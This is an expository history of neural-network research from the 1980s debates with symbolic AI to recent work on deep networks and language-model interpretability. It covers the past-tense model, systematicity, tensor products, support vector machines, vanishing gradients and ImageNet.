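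The 1985 report acknowledged that back-propagation has all the problems of any hill-climbing method, and Minsky and Papert agreed. The report claimed that these problems rarely caused trouble "as a practical matter", but Minsky and Papert objected that a few dozen small experiments could not support so general a statement. They were right about that in 1988. They also predicted that networks with several layers would do no better than perceptrons at deciding whether a figure is connected, and nobody in the PDP group had shown otherwise.

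Stephen Grossberg, himself a neural-network researcher, raised a different objection in 1987. The backward pass needs the weights of the forward connections, because each error signal is multiplied by wₖⱼ on its way back. A nerve fibre carries signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with the same strengths, and Grossberg saw no plausible way for it to copy those strengths. Rumelhart and colleagues had already acknowledged in *Nature* in 1986 that the procedure in its current form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and recommended looking for a more biological way to follow the gradient. Rosenblatt might have considered this a serious failure, since he had insisted that the perceptron was first of all a brain model.

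## The neural and symbolic camps, 1986 to 2000

The PDP group offered its networks as an explanation of human thought, a subject that symbolic researchers had regarded as theirs since the late 1950s. In their view, nerve cells matter to thinking only as circuits matter to a computer program. Something has to carry out the steps, but one can describe the steps exactly without mentioning what carries them out.

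Connectionists agreed that people often behave as if they followed rules, but doubted that the rules are stored anywhere in the mind. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the second PDP volume, Rumelhart and McClelland compare such behavior to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's pattern, but the pattern arises from balls of wax pressing on one another, and none of them contains the rule.

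### The past-tense model

Children learning English go through three overlapping stages with the past tense. In the first, they use a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and get them right, as in "came" and "went". In the second, they start to say "comed" or "camed", and if an adult invents a verb such as "rick", they tend to say that someone "ricked". In the third, the correct irregular forms return. Many psychologists took the second stage as strong evidence that children had learned a rule.

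Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that goes through the same stages. Its input is the sound of a verb's stem and its output is the sound of the past tense. To fit words of any length onto a fixed set of units, they broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # for a word boundary, "cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#. Their 35 sounds would make 42,875 triples, so they replaced each sound with a few of its properties. The middle triple of "came" switches on units such as "stop, vowel, nasal" and "unvoiced, vowel, voiced". They used 460 of these units for the input and another 460 for the output.

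The most disputed network in the PDP volumes was a perceptron with one layer of trainable connections, and it did not use back-propagation. Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, with 211,600 weights and no hidden layer. The network was trained with Rosenblatt's error-correction rule, although its output units switched on with a probability, as in the Boltzmann machine.

Training began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds the network did well on all ten. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 more verbs, of which 334 were regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. Its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped at once. For about 20 rounds, the network favoured forms like "comed" over the correct ones, and then it slowly recovered.

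They use a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs to show why this happens. Each input pattern turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output should be the same pattern with 7 and 8 swapped, except that the pattern 1, 4, 7 should stay unchanged. After training on this exception and one regular pattern, the network gets each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. They then train it on all 18 patterns. Within ten rounds it wrongly swaps 7 and 8 in the exception too, because the other 17 patterns push the weights that way. The corrections for the exception build up only once the network makes few mistakes on the regular patterns, and after 500 rounds it is nearly always right.

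In the final test, the network was given 86 less common verbs it had never seen, and it got over 90% of the output features right. It had also picked up some minor patterns, producing "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", each alongside a regularised form. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that one can explain how children learn the past tense without treating a rule as "anything more than a description of the language".

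### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied with *On Language and Connectionism*, a paper several times the usual length. It calls the model a tour de force and praises it for making precise predictions, which theories of language learning seldom did, but then criticizes it in detail.

Some of their objections concern the coding. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" means straight and "albalbal" means ramrod straight, but both words break into the same set of triples, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although speakers easily turn one such form into the other, as when Old English "brid" became "bird". The network could also learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy them, although no human language forms words by reversal.

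Another objection is that sound alone does not determine the past tense. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". An army that surrounds a city has "ringed" it, because verbs that come from nouns are regular even if they sound like irregular verbs. A network that receives only the sound cannot represent these differences.

They also argue that a network without rules does not capture what the regular past-tense ending has in common with other English endings. The pronunciation of the ending in "walked", "jogged" and "patted" depends on the last sound of the stem. The same pattern appears in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked", "winged" and "one-handed", and a similar one appears in plurals. A rule about sounds covers all of these, whereas the model treats the past tense in isolation.

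The two sides also scored the same test differently. Of the 86 new verbs, 72 were regular. Rumelhart and McClelland set aside six for which the network gave no answer strong enough to count, and reported that the correct form was among its answers for 60 of the other 66. Pinker and Prince counted a verb as a failure if the network gave no answer or gave a wrong one, even alongside the right one. By that count it failed on 24 of the 72, including "jump" and "pump", for which it gave no answer, and "mail", for which one of its answers was "membled".

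Pinker and Prince have the stronger argument about adults, since anyone who speaks English can give the past tense of "jump". They trace the network's failure to the lack of a variable, a symbol that can stand for any stem regardless of its sound. The network only links features of the input to features of the output, so it can fail to produce a clear answer for an unfamiliar combination. Pinker and Prince proposed that people memorise irregular forms and produce regular ones by rule.

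The model's main appeal was that it reproduced the stages children go through, but this result depended on the training schedule. Its accuracy on irregular verbs dipped when the number of verbs jumped from 10 to 420. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this exaggerated the change in a child's vocabulary, but thought children's vocabularies also grow fairly abruptly. Pinker's group later searched transcripts of children's speech and found no link between putting regular endings on irregular verbs and a growing share of regular verbs.

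### Hidden units and later models

Several of these faults came from one design, which connectionists soon changed. In 1991, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman used back-propagation to train a network with 30 hidden units on an artificial vocabulary of three-sound verbs. The network's performance on individual irregular verbs got worse and then recovered even when the vocabulary stayed the same, so the dip did not require a sudden influx of regular verbs. Other networks received information about a word's meaning as well as its sound, which is enough to distinguish "ring" from "wring".

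Pinker and Prince wrote to the psychologist Stevan Harnad that they had never claimed such networks "cannot learn the past tense rule, or anything else, in principle". They wanted to know how people learn it. Prince and Pinker (1988) add that a network powerful enough to learn anything explains nothing until someone identifies the rules it implements. This is a fair warning about hidden units in general, but it also applies to rules, because a theorist can write a rule for almost any pattern after seeing the data.

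The argument then turned to predictions that could separate the theories, and McClelland and Patterson list several for the regular past tense. If it comes from a symbolic rule, they argue, children should acquire it suddenly, and neither the sound nor the meaning of a verb should affect its use. If it comes from a network, children should acquire it gradually, and both should matter. They think the evidence favours the network on each point, though McClelland was not a neutral judge. Symbolic researchers also built programs that learned from examples. By 1994 the past tense had become what Ling calls "a landmark task" for models of the mind, and his *Predicting Irregular Past Tenses*, published that year, compares symbolic programs and networks with native speakers.

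Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut find it unclear who won. They think the model's lasting effect was to get language researchers to study the statistics of what people hear.

Modern networks no longer have the old flaws. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network that reads a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense the same way, so it needs no triples. It learned nearly all its training verbs, including the irregular ones, and got almost every new regular verb right. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater compared this kind of network with people's choices for invented verbs. The match varied from one training run to the next, and even the combined results fitted people's choices less well than an older rule-based model did.

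Large language models now inflect English verbs almost without error, though nobody gave them a past-tense rule. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) gave the model GPT-J invented adjectives and tested whether it formed nouns from them with "-ness" or "-ity". A rule and an analogy with similar words predicted its choices equally well where English is consistent, but the analogy did better where English varies. This supports Rumelhart and McClelland's general idea that one mechanism can produce both the regular pattern and the exceptions. It does not settle what children do, since a language model learns from far more words than any child hears.

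### The systematicity argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general attack, also in 1988. Their target was the idea that networks could replace symbols in the explanation of thought at all. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the symbolic tradition is committed to a "language of thought", meaning mental symbols that combine as words do in a sentence, and connectionism is not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

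1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary.
2. A symbol system explains this, because both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same operation.
3. The units of a network have only causal connections with one another. One can build a network that represents the first thought but not the second, so being a network does not explain why minds are systematic.
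4. One can also build a network whose states have parts that combine like symbols. But that is just a way of implementing a symbol system.
5. So connectionism either fails to explain thought or describes how the brain implements symbols.

*Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma that any connectionist alternative must escape. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had made a simpler version of the point in 1985, arguing that other systems can compute anything that networks with distributed memories can. As Olazaran recounts, Rumelhart and McClelland answered that two systems can compute the same thing and still differ in how long they take and how they fail under load, both of which psychologists measure.

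That answer does not deal with systematicity, and connectionists disagreed about how to deal with it. Some rejected the first premise and called the supposed regularity spurious, according to *Connectionism and the language of thought*. One critic pointed out that people who readily accept "Lions eat people" may balk at "People eat lions". This objection is weak, because a person must have a thought to find it absurd.

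The second premise is more vulnerable. A programmer can write a symbol system that stores "Mary loves Paul" as a single unbreakable symbol, or one that allows "Mary" only before the verb. Neither would be systematic. So symbols alone do not explain systematicity, and one must also explain why the mind has the right symbols and the right rules for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded that networks guarantee systematicity, but symbol systems do not guarantee it either. Still, they were right that connectionists needed to explain how a network could keep track of who loves whom.

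### Binding roles to fillers

Paul Smolensky, a member of the PDP group, responded to the challenge. He first argued that patterns of activity can have parts without having symbols. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it is found in a cup, with features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Coffee in another setting leaves a different pattern.

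Systematicity seems to need the same representation of Mary in both thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with parts that change with their surroundings. Smolensky's tensor products, which he set out fully in 1990, provide a representation that stays the same. Each thing (a filler) is a list of numbers, and so is each role it can play. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second. A whole thought is represented by the sum of its bindings.

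Let Mary be (1, 2) and Paul (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Two numbers times two numbers makes four products, so four units are enough:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Paul as loved one | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| "Mary loves Paul" (sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| "Paul loves Mary" | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

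Simply adding Mary to Paul would give (4, 3) for both thoughts and lose the difference between them, which the tensor product keeps. The lover in "Mary loves Paul" can be found by multiplying each pair of units by (1, 1) and adding the results within each pair. The first pair gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. These are then halved, because each role list has a squared length of 2, to give (1, 2), which is Mary. The same steps with (1, −1) give 6 and 2, and halving gives (3, 1), which is Paul. The recovery is exact because the two role lists are at right angles.

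Each recovery is a weighted sum, so a layer of ordinary connections can compute it, and the same weights work for any filler. A network wired like this can represent either thought if it can represent the other. But it needs many units. With 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, a simple thought takes 1,000 units, and each further level of nesting, as in "Anna knows that Mary loves Paul", multiplies that number by ten.

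Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this did not solve the problem. The words of a written sentence are physically present and can have effects, but no unit or group of units in the table represents Mary. One can calculate her representation from the total, but they denied that something merely recoverable could cause anything. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because a later layer of the network can do the calculation and act on the result.

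Whether Smolensky's network implements a language of thought then depends largely on what counts as one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes implementing some language of thought from implementing one that symbolic researchers had already designed, and argues that some of the most interesting networks do the former. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, note that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the camps. That seems right, and it leaves the experimental question of whether a network will become systematic through training if nobody wires in the roles.

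### Tests of systematic generalisation

For a long time, neural networks mostly failed to combine familiar words in new ways. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018) trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the networks got nearly all of them right. In a harder test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs. The best network then carried out commands like "jump twice" correctly only about 1% of the time. A person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can easily work out "jump twice", so the result is a strong example of the weakness Fodor and Pylyshyn had described in neural networks.

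Part of the trouble was in the details of training. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the score on a similar test from 35% to 81% with ordinary changes, such as training for longer and encoding word positions differently. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a standard network on a long series of small artificial languages, each with new word meanings, so that it had to learn to combine words after seeing very few examples of them. The network then did as well as people on a test with invented words and solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly. It still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in training.

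Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that enlarging a network and its training data can be enough for it to handle new combinations of familiar components, provided the training tasks cover the possible combinations well. In the networks that succeeded, the researchers could recover the components of a task from weighted sums of the hidden units' activations. Smolensky had designed his patterns to allow this kind of recovery, whereas these networks developed such patterns through training.

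These results refute the claim that a network can be systematic only if someone builds a symbol system into it. They do not refute all of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, which required systematicity to follow from the mind's architecture. In these experiments, it depended on the network's training. People's systematicity may also depend on their experience, but the experiments do not show this.

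### The rush into the field

Most of the people who took up neural networks in the late 1980s had little stake in the language of thought. A 1990 survey by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, which Olazaran reports, covered 700 researchers in thirty countries. About 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from physical science, 18% from computer science and only 5% from psychology and cognitive science. Three quarters had entered the field since 1984. By Rappa and Debackere's count of publications, the community grew from about 200 people in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988.

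Attendance at neural network meetings grew just as fast. In 1986, 160 people went to a conference at Snowbird, Utah, and the organisers turned others away. Nobody there recognised Widrow until a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, and he raised his hand and introduced himself. Everybody then wanted to hear about the early days. In June 1987, 1,500 people came to the first International Conference on Neural Networks in San Diego, where 25 companies showed products. The International Neural Network Society was announced there and had 1,200 members by the end of the year. That autumn, about 750 people attended the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference in Denver.

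ARPA, now called DARPA, had long been the main patron of symbolic AI. In October 1987 it began a study of neural networks, with Widrow as director, which led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, told a conference in 1988 that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, and its deputy director of research admitted that this was a gamble, because no theory showed that large networks would do well on large problems. One aim was to compare networks with symbolic AI and other methods on tasks such as recognising speech. Other American agencies, the European Community and several governments started their own programmes.

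Minsky spoke at the same 1988 conference. "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil," he began, then repeated his criticisms of back-propagation.

### Divisions within the camps

The two camps were less unified than their arguments suggest. Pinker and Prince distinguish connectionists who wanted to eliminate symbols from explanations of thought, those who wanted to build symbol systems out of networks, and those who expected networks to lead to new kinds of symbols. Hinton had worked with David Touretzky on building symbol systems, using networks to carry out the steps of a symbolic program. Smolensky, Rumelhart and McClelland made the bolder claim that symbolic theories approximate what the network does.

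On the symbolic side, Newell believed he was close to a single theory of the mind, in which all knowledge takes the form of "if this, then do that" rules. Fodor defended the language of thought but fiercely criticized much symbolic AI. Tomaso Poggio, who studied machine vision at MIT, joked that brain scientists caught a virus every 20 years, and that connectionism was the latest strain after perceptrons.

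Papert thought Newell and the PDP group were making the same mistake by looking for one mechanism that would account for all intelligence. He argued that even if every thought depends on the same basic mechanism, knowing that mechanism explains little about any particular kind of thinking, just as knowing how life began does not explain why tigers have stripes. He wanted AI researchers to study how kinds of knowledge differ, and which tasks are easy or hard for which machines. He attributed the revival of neural networks mainly to culture, including a turn away from hard-edged rationalism and a public fascination with supercomputers and the brain.

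His criticism of universal claims was reasonable in 1988, when the evidence for them consisted of toy problems. It has held up poorly as a forecast, since one general method of training has now produced systems that translate, write programs and prove theorems. His advice about tasks has held up better. The "jump" test, for example, was informative because Lake and Baroni chose a task that would expose a particular weakness.

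The personal hostility was also newer and less widespread than people often assume. Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, points out that Minsky built a learning network in 1951 and was still proving theorems about networks in 1972. Rumelhart told Berkeley in 1994 that he regarded his own work as part of AI and thought talk of AI being dead was mistaken. Berkeley blames the quarrel partly on the PDP volumes, the zeal of new converts, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper.

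### Support vector machines

In the 1990s neural networks lost ground in machine learning more to statistical methods than to symbolic AI. The most successful of these methods was the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed at Bell Laboratories between 1992 and 1995. It addresses a weakness in Rosenblatt's error correction, which stops at the first weights that work, however narrowly. In the earlier AND example, it stopped at weights of −2, 2 and 1. The dividing line for those weights runs through the point (1,0), so the slightest error in that input could change the answer. A support vector machine picks the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. For AND, this line is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which is about 0.35 from the nearest points.

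A straight line cannot separate exclusive-or, so the machine also needs features that combine inputs, such as "both of these points are lit". The Mark I's grid of 400 points has 79,800 pairs. Vapnik's group used a shortcut called a kernel to avoid computing a feature for each pair. The machine needs only the number of features that two pictures share, and the kernel calculates this from the number of lit points they share. If two pictures share s lit points, they share s(s − 1)/2 lit pairs, so 30 shared points make 435 shared pairs. Other kernels do the same for even larger sets of features.

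Engineers had good reasons to prefer support vector machines to back-propagation. Training has no poor local minima, so two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. The method requires no network design, and Vapnik's theory related the width of the gap between classes to the errors to expect on new data. Networks with many layers were still hard to train, and on the small data sets of the time, support vector machines often did as well as neural networks or better.

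Kernel methods also could not learn their own features, the ability the PDP group had been proudest of. The kernel fixes the features in advance and training sets only the weight of each example, much as Rosenblatt had fixed his A-units and trained the connections to the R-units. Someone has to choose a kernel that suits the problem.

In March 1995 Vapnik bet Larry Jackel a fancy dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995. Jackel, who ran the Bell Laboratories department where Vapnik and LeCun worked, bet another that by 2000 there would be a proper theory of why large networks worked. Both lost, but Vapnik had judged the mood correctly. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt, reports that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS pointed out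 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

Psychologists had less reason to switch, because a support vector machine may sort data well but does not help explain how a child's errors come and go or how brain damage affects reading. Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala note in *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing* that networks remained influential in cognitive science from the mid-1980s onwards. Articles in a special issue for the 25th anniversary of the PDP volumes, introduced by Rogers and McClelland, used the PDP approach to study perception, memory, language and consciousness.

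## Feature hierarchies learned by back-propagation, 1987 to 2026

In the family-tree experiment of 1986, hidden units came to represent unlabelled facts, such as a person's generation. But the data covered only 24 people. Good evidence that back-propagation builds feature hierarchies would require real data, later layers that combine the features of earlier ones, and a comparison with untrained hidden units. The early results provide only part of this evidence.

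### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, used back-propagation to turn spelling into speech sounds. Their network, NETtalk, takes in seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. The neighbouring letters matter because the same letter can have different sounds, as "c" does in "cent" and "cat". Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, and 26 output units describe the sound by properties such as voicing and where in the mouth the speaker forms it. The network has 18,629 weights.

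On the 1,000 most common English words, a network with no hidden units got 82% of the sounds right, and one with 120 hidden units got 98%. Without further training, the larger network got 77% right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, most of which were not in its training set. Five training passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%. The networks were too small to memorise the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimate that the version with 80 hidden units could store about 80,000 bits in its weights, while the dictionary takes up nearly two million.

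To see what NETtalk's hidden units had learned, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged their activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, then grouped the pairings that produced similar activity. Vowels and consonants fell into completely separate groups. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with quite different weights but nearly the same groups. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities at once.

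The separation of vowels from consonants is less impressive than it looks, because the output units already describe vowels by their height and consonants by types such as "stop" and "nasal". The training data therefore came close to labelling the two classes. NETtalk's single hidden layer also cannot form a feature hierarchy. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did try two layers of 80 hidden units, which got 80% on the dictionary without further training, only slightly better than the 77% from a single layer with about the same number of weights.

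### Reading postal digits

In 1989, LeCun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network with two layers of feature detectors. It read handwritten digits from ZIP codes on mail that had passed through Buffalo, New York, the city where Rosenblatt's laboratory had built the Mark I. The input was a 16 by 16 image of one digit, and the layout was much like that of Fukushima's neocognitron:

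- The first hidden layer has four groups of 576 units. Each unit sees a patch of 5 by 5 points, and all the units in a group share the same 26 weights, so each group looks for one feature everywhere in the image.
- The second layer averages the first over blocks of 2 by 2 units, which makes the network less sensitive to small shifts.
- The third layer has 12 groups of 64 units, which look for combinations of the averaged features.
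- The fourth layer averages again, and its units feed ten output units, one per digit.

Because of weight sharing, the network's 98,442 connections had only 2,578 separate weights. Fukushima had trained his detectors without labels, and the Bell Laboratories group's earlier digit reader had used hand-designed first layers. The new network learned the features in both detecting layers from the error at its output.

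Training took three days on a workstation. The network misclassified 3.4% of the 2,707 test digits. All the errors were on the 2,007 handwritten digits, for an error rate of about 4.6% on those. To reach a 1% error rate on handwritten digits, it had to reject 9% of them as too uncertain. LeCun and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the test digits, so that result is somewhat flattering. However, they attribute about half the errors to earlier processing that separated the digits badly, and another quarter to wrong labels.

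For this practical task, back-propagation had trained one layer of features on top of another. But the designers had supplied the small patches, the weight sharing and the averaging, and they did not report how the same layout would have performed with random detectors.

### Why error signals shrink

Adding more layers often made networks worse. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues recall that deep networks had generally done no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and that researchers seldom reported this because it was a negative result.

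One cause is that each step back multiplies the error signal by the slope of a unit's output, which for the logistic function is never more than 0.25. In a chain with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1, the error signal therefore shrinks at least fourfold at each step back:

| Layers back from the output | Largest possible share of the error signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
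| 5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.000001 |

Larger weights do not reliably keep the error signal from shrinking. Suppose the previous unit's output is 0.5 and there is no bias. A weight of 4 gives a sum of 2, where the slope is 0.105, so the error signal is multiplied by 0.42. A weight of 10 gives a sum of 5, where the slope is only 0.0066, and the factor falls to 0.07. If a bias keeps the sum near zero, the weight of 10 gives a factor of 2.5, and the error signal grows rapidly from layer to layer instead.

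Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis and again in a later paper, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. He studied networks whose units feed back into one another, so that each time step acts as another layer. In one task the network had to store the first symbol of a sequence and output it at the end. A standard gradient method learned this in up to 78% of runs when the delay was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's design, long short-term memory, learned it in every run with a delay of 100 steps. Its memory units add new input to their old value, so an error signal can pass back through them without shrinking.

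### Training one layer at a time

Researchers found a way to train deeper layered networks in 2006 by going back to learning without an output error. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has no connections between its hidden units:

1. Show an image and record which input units and hidden units are on together.
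2. Let the hidden units reconstruct the image, and record the same thing again.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the difference, so that the reconstructions come to resemble the images.
4. Freeze the layer, and use the activity of its hidden units as the data for the next layer.

The last layer also received the digit labels, and a slower procedure then adjusted all the weights together. The network made 1.25% errors on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits, against 1.5% for the best back-propagation networks not designed specifically for images. The final adjustment did not use back-propagation either, so the result supports deep networks but not learning from the output error.

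Bengio and colleagues combined the two methods, using this kind of pretraining to set the starting weights and back-propagation to adjust them. On a task of predicting cotton prices, a deep network had an error rate of 43.0% on new data without pretraining and 35.8% with it. The rate fell to 31.4% when the pretraining also made some use of the correct answers, which fits the earlier worry about Fukushima's networks that features formed without regard to the task can miss information useful for it. The error rate on the training data also fell, from 45.2% to 35.7% and then 27.5%, so the network without pretraining had been failing to fit even the examples it was trained on.

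### Starting weights, units and shortcuts

Pretraining turned out to be unnecessary if the network started well. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, examined the usual practice of drawing the starting weights at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in a layer. The variance of such a weight is 1/(3n). An error signal adds up contributions from n later units, so its variance changes by a factor of

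n × 1/(3n) = 1/3

per layer, even if every slope is 1. After five layers, 1/243 of the variance is left. They proposed a wider range that makes the factor 1 when all layers are the same size. For layers of 1,000 units, the limits go from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

They found a separate fault in logistic units. Early in training, the random features in the last hidden layer carry little information about the answer, so gradient descent switches them off, as it did in the T and C problem of 1986. A logistic unit that is off has almost no slope, so it blocks the error signals to earlier layers. With four hidden layers, the last layer took about 100 passes to recover, and with five it never did. Units that range from −1 to 1 do not have this fault, because their slope is greatest at zero.

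Glorot and Bengio found that, with the old starting weights, the error signals shrank towards the input as expected, but the gradients for the weights were about the same size in every layer. A weight's gradient is an error signal times an incoming signal, and the incoming signals shrank in the opposite direction, towards the output. So small error signals, the usual explanation for slow learning in early layers, were not always enough to explain it.

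Around the same time, researchers began to use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An active unit has a slope of 1, so it passes the error signal back without reducing it.

Shortcut connections, which became common in 2015, let networks grow much deeper. A group of layers computes some function g(x) of its input x, and the network adds the input back:

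output = x + g(x)

The slope is 1 + g′(x), so even if g′ is close to zero, the error signal passes back almost unchanged. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that, on a set of small photographs, a network without shortcuts made more errors on its training data with 56 layers of weights than with 20. With shortcuts, the deeper networks did better, and a version with 152 layers won the 2015 ImageNet image-recognition contest.

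### ImageNet and the features of image networks

The best-known demonstration had come three years earlier. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It had 60 million weights, about 23,000 times as many as LeCun's digit reader. The network had five layers of feature detectors with shared weights, followed by three fully connected layers. It used ReLUs and started from random weights without pretraining.

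The usual measure counts an error if the right class is not among the network's five best guesses. Krizhevsky and colleagues report an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 test photographs. They entered a version of the network in the 2012 contest, where its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In a later review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit this result with the rapid spread of deep learning in computer vision. Depth mattered, since removing any one middle layer raised the share of wrong first guesses by about two percentage points.

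In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University examined what the layers of a similar network detected. They found the photographs that activated a unit most strongly and ran the signals backwards from that unit to the image, much as Fukushima had done with the cognitron in 1975. First-layer units responded to edges and patches of colour, and second-layer units to corners and other combinations of edges. Third-layer units responded to textures, and units in the fourth and fifth layers to things such as dogs' faces, birds' legs and whole objects. The network had learned from labelled photographs the kind of hierarchy that Rosenblatt had designed by hand, from line detectors up to letters.

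Networks can also learn object detectors from unlabeled images. The lecture slides *Neural Nets* (2014) reprint results from a deep network in which the best unit for detecting faces was 81.7% accurate. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. The best unit in a one-layer network scored 71%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters taken from the training images scored 74%.

The images that activate a unit most strongly can be misleading, however, because they leave out everything else that activates it. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested several networks on altered photographs, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People almost always classified these images by shape, but a standard ImageNet network used texture in more than three quarters of its decisions. A network with units that detect ears and legs may therefore still rely mostly on fur to recognise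 an animal.

### Features in language models

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because each one, like most of NETtalk's hidden units, helps represent many features. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider network to reproduce the model's internal activity, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of the second network's units off at any one time. Each of those units then tends to represent something recognisable.

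Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used 30 million such features to study the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a picture of what activates a unit, because the researchers changed features and observed the effect. The experiment also shows later features depending on earlier ones. But the researchers say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

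A list of separate features can also be a clumsy description. Later in 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied how the same model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found many features that each responded to a certain range of line lengths. Together, the activity patterns lay along a smooth curve, so a simpler description was that the model represented one quantity, the number of characters so far in the line.

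Two other results from 2025 are more worrying for the method. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained the second network twice on the same model, changing only its random starting weights, and in one large case only about 30% of the features matched between the two runs. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the method to language models whose own weights were still random. The features were about as easy to interpret as those of trained models, by the standard automatic scores, probably because text has so much structure that even a random network responds differently to different kinds of words. Finding a recognisable feature therefore does not show that training created it.

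### Random against trained features

Random hidden units were Rosenblatt's original design, so they make a natural test of how much training the earlier layers adds. A kernel machine provides a related test, since its features are also fixed in advance. In a talk, LeCun (2006) compared the two approaches on pictures of objects that varied in position and had cluttered backgrounds, with 291,600 training examples:

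| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a fixed kernel | 43.3% |
| Network trained by back-propagation | 7.8% |
| The trained network's features, with a support vector machine in place of its last layer | 5.9% |

The support vector machine did very well once it had the trained features, so its poor result in the first row was due to its fixed features. But the network also had small patches and shared weights, which the kernel lacked. Some of the apparent benefit of training in the table therefore comes from this layout.

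Kevin Jarrett, LeCun and two colleagues separated these effects in 2009. They built a network with two stages of feature detection and pooling, left the detectors at random values, and trained only the final classifier. It recognised almost 63% of the pictures in a test with 101 kinds of object. Pretraining the detectors and then adjusting them by back-propagation raised this only to just over 65%. The training set had just 30 pictures of each kind, too few to teach the detectors much. So with a good layout and little data, random features can do nearly as well as trained ones.

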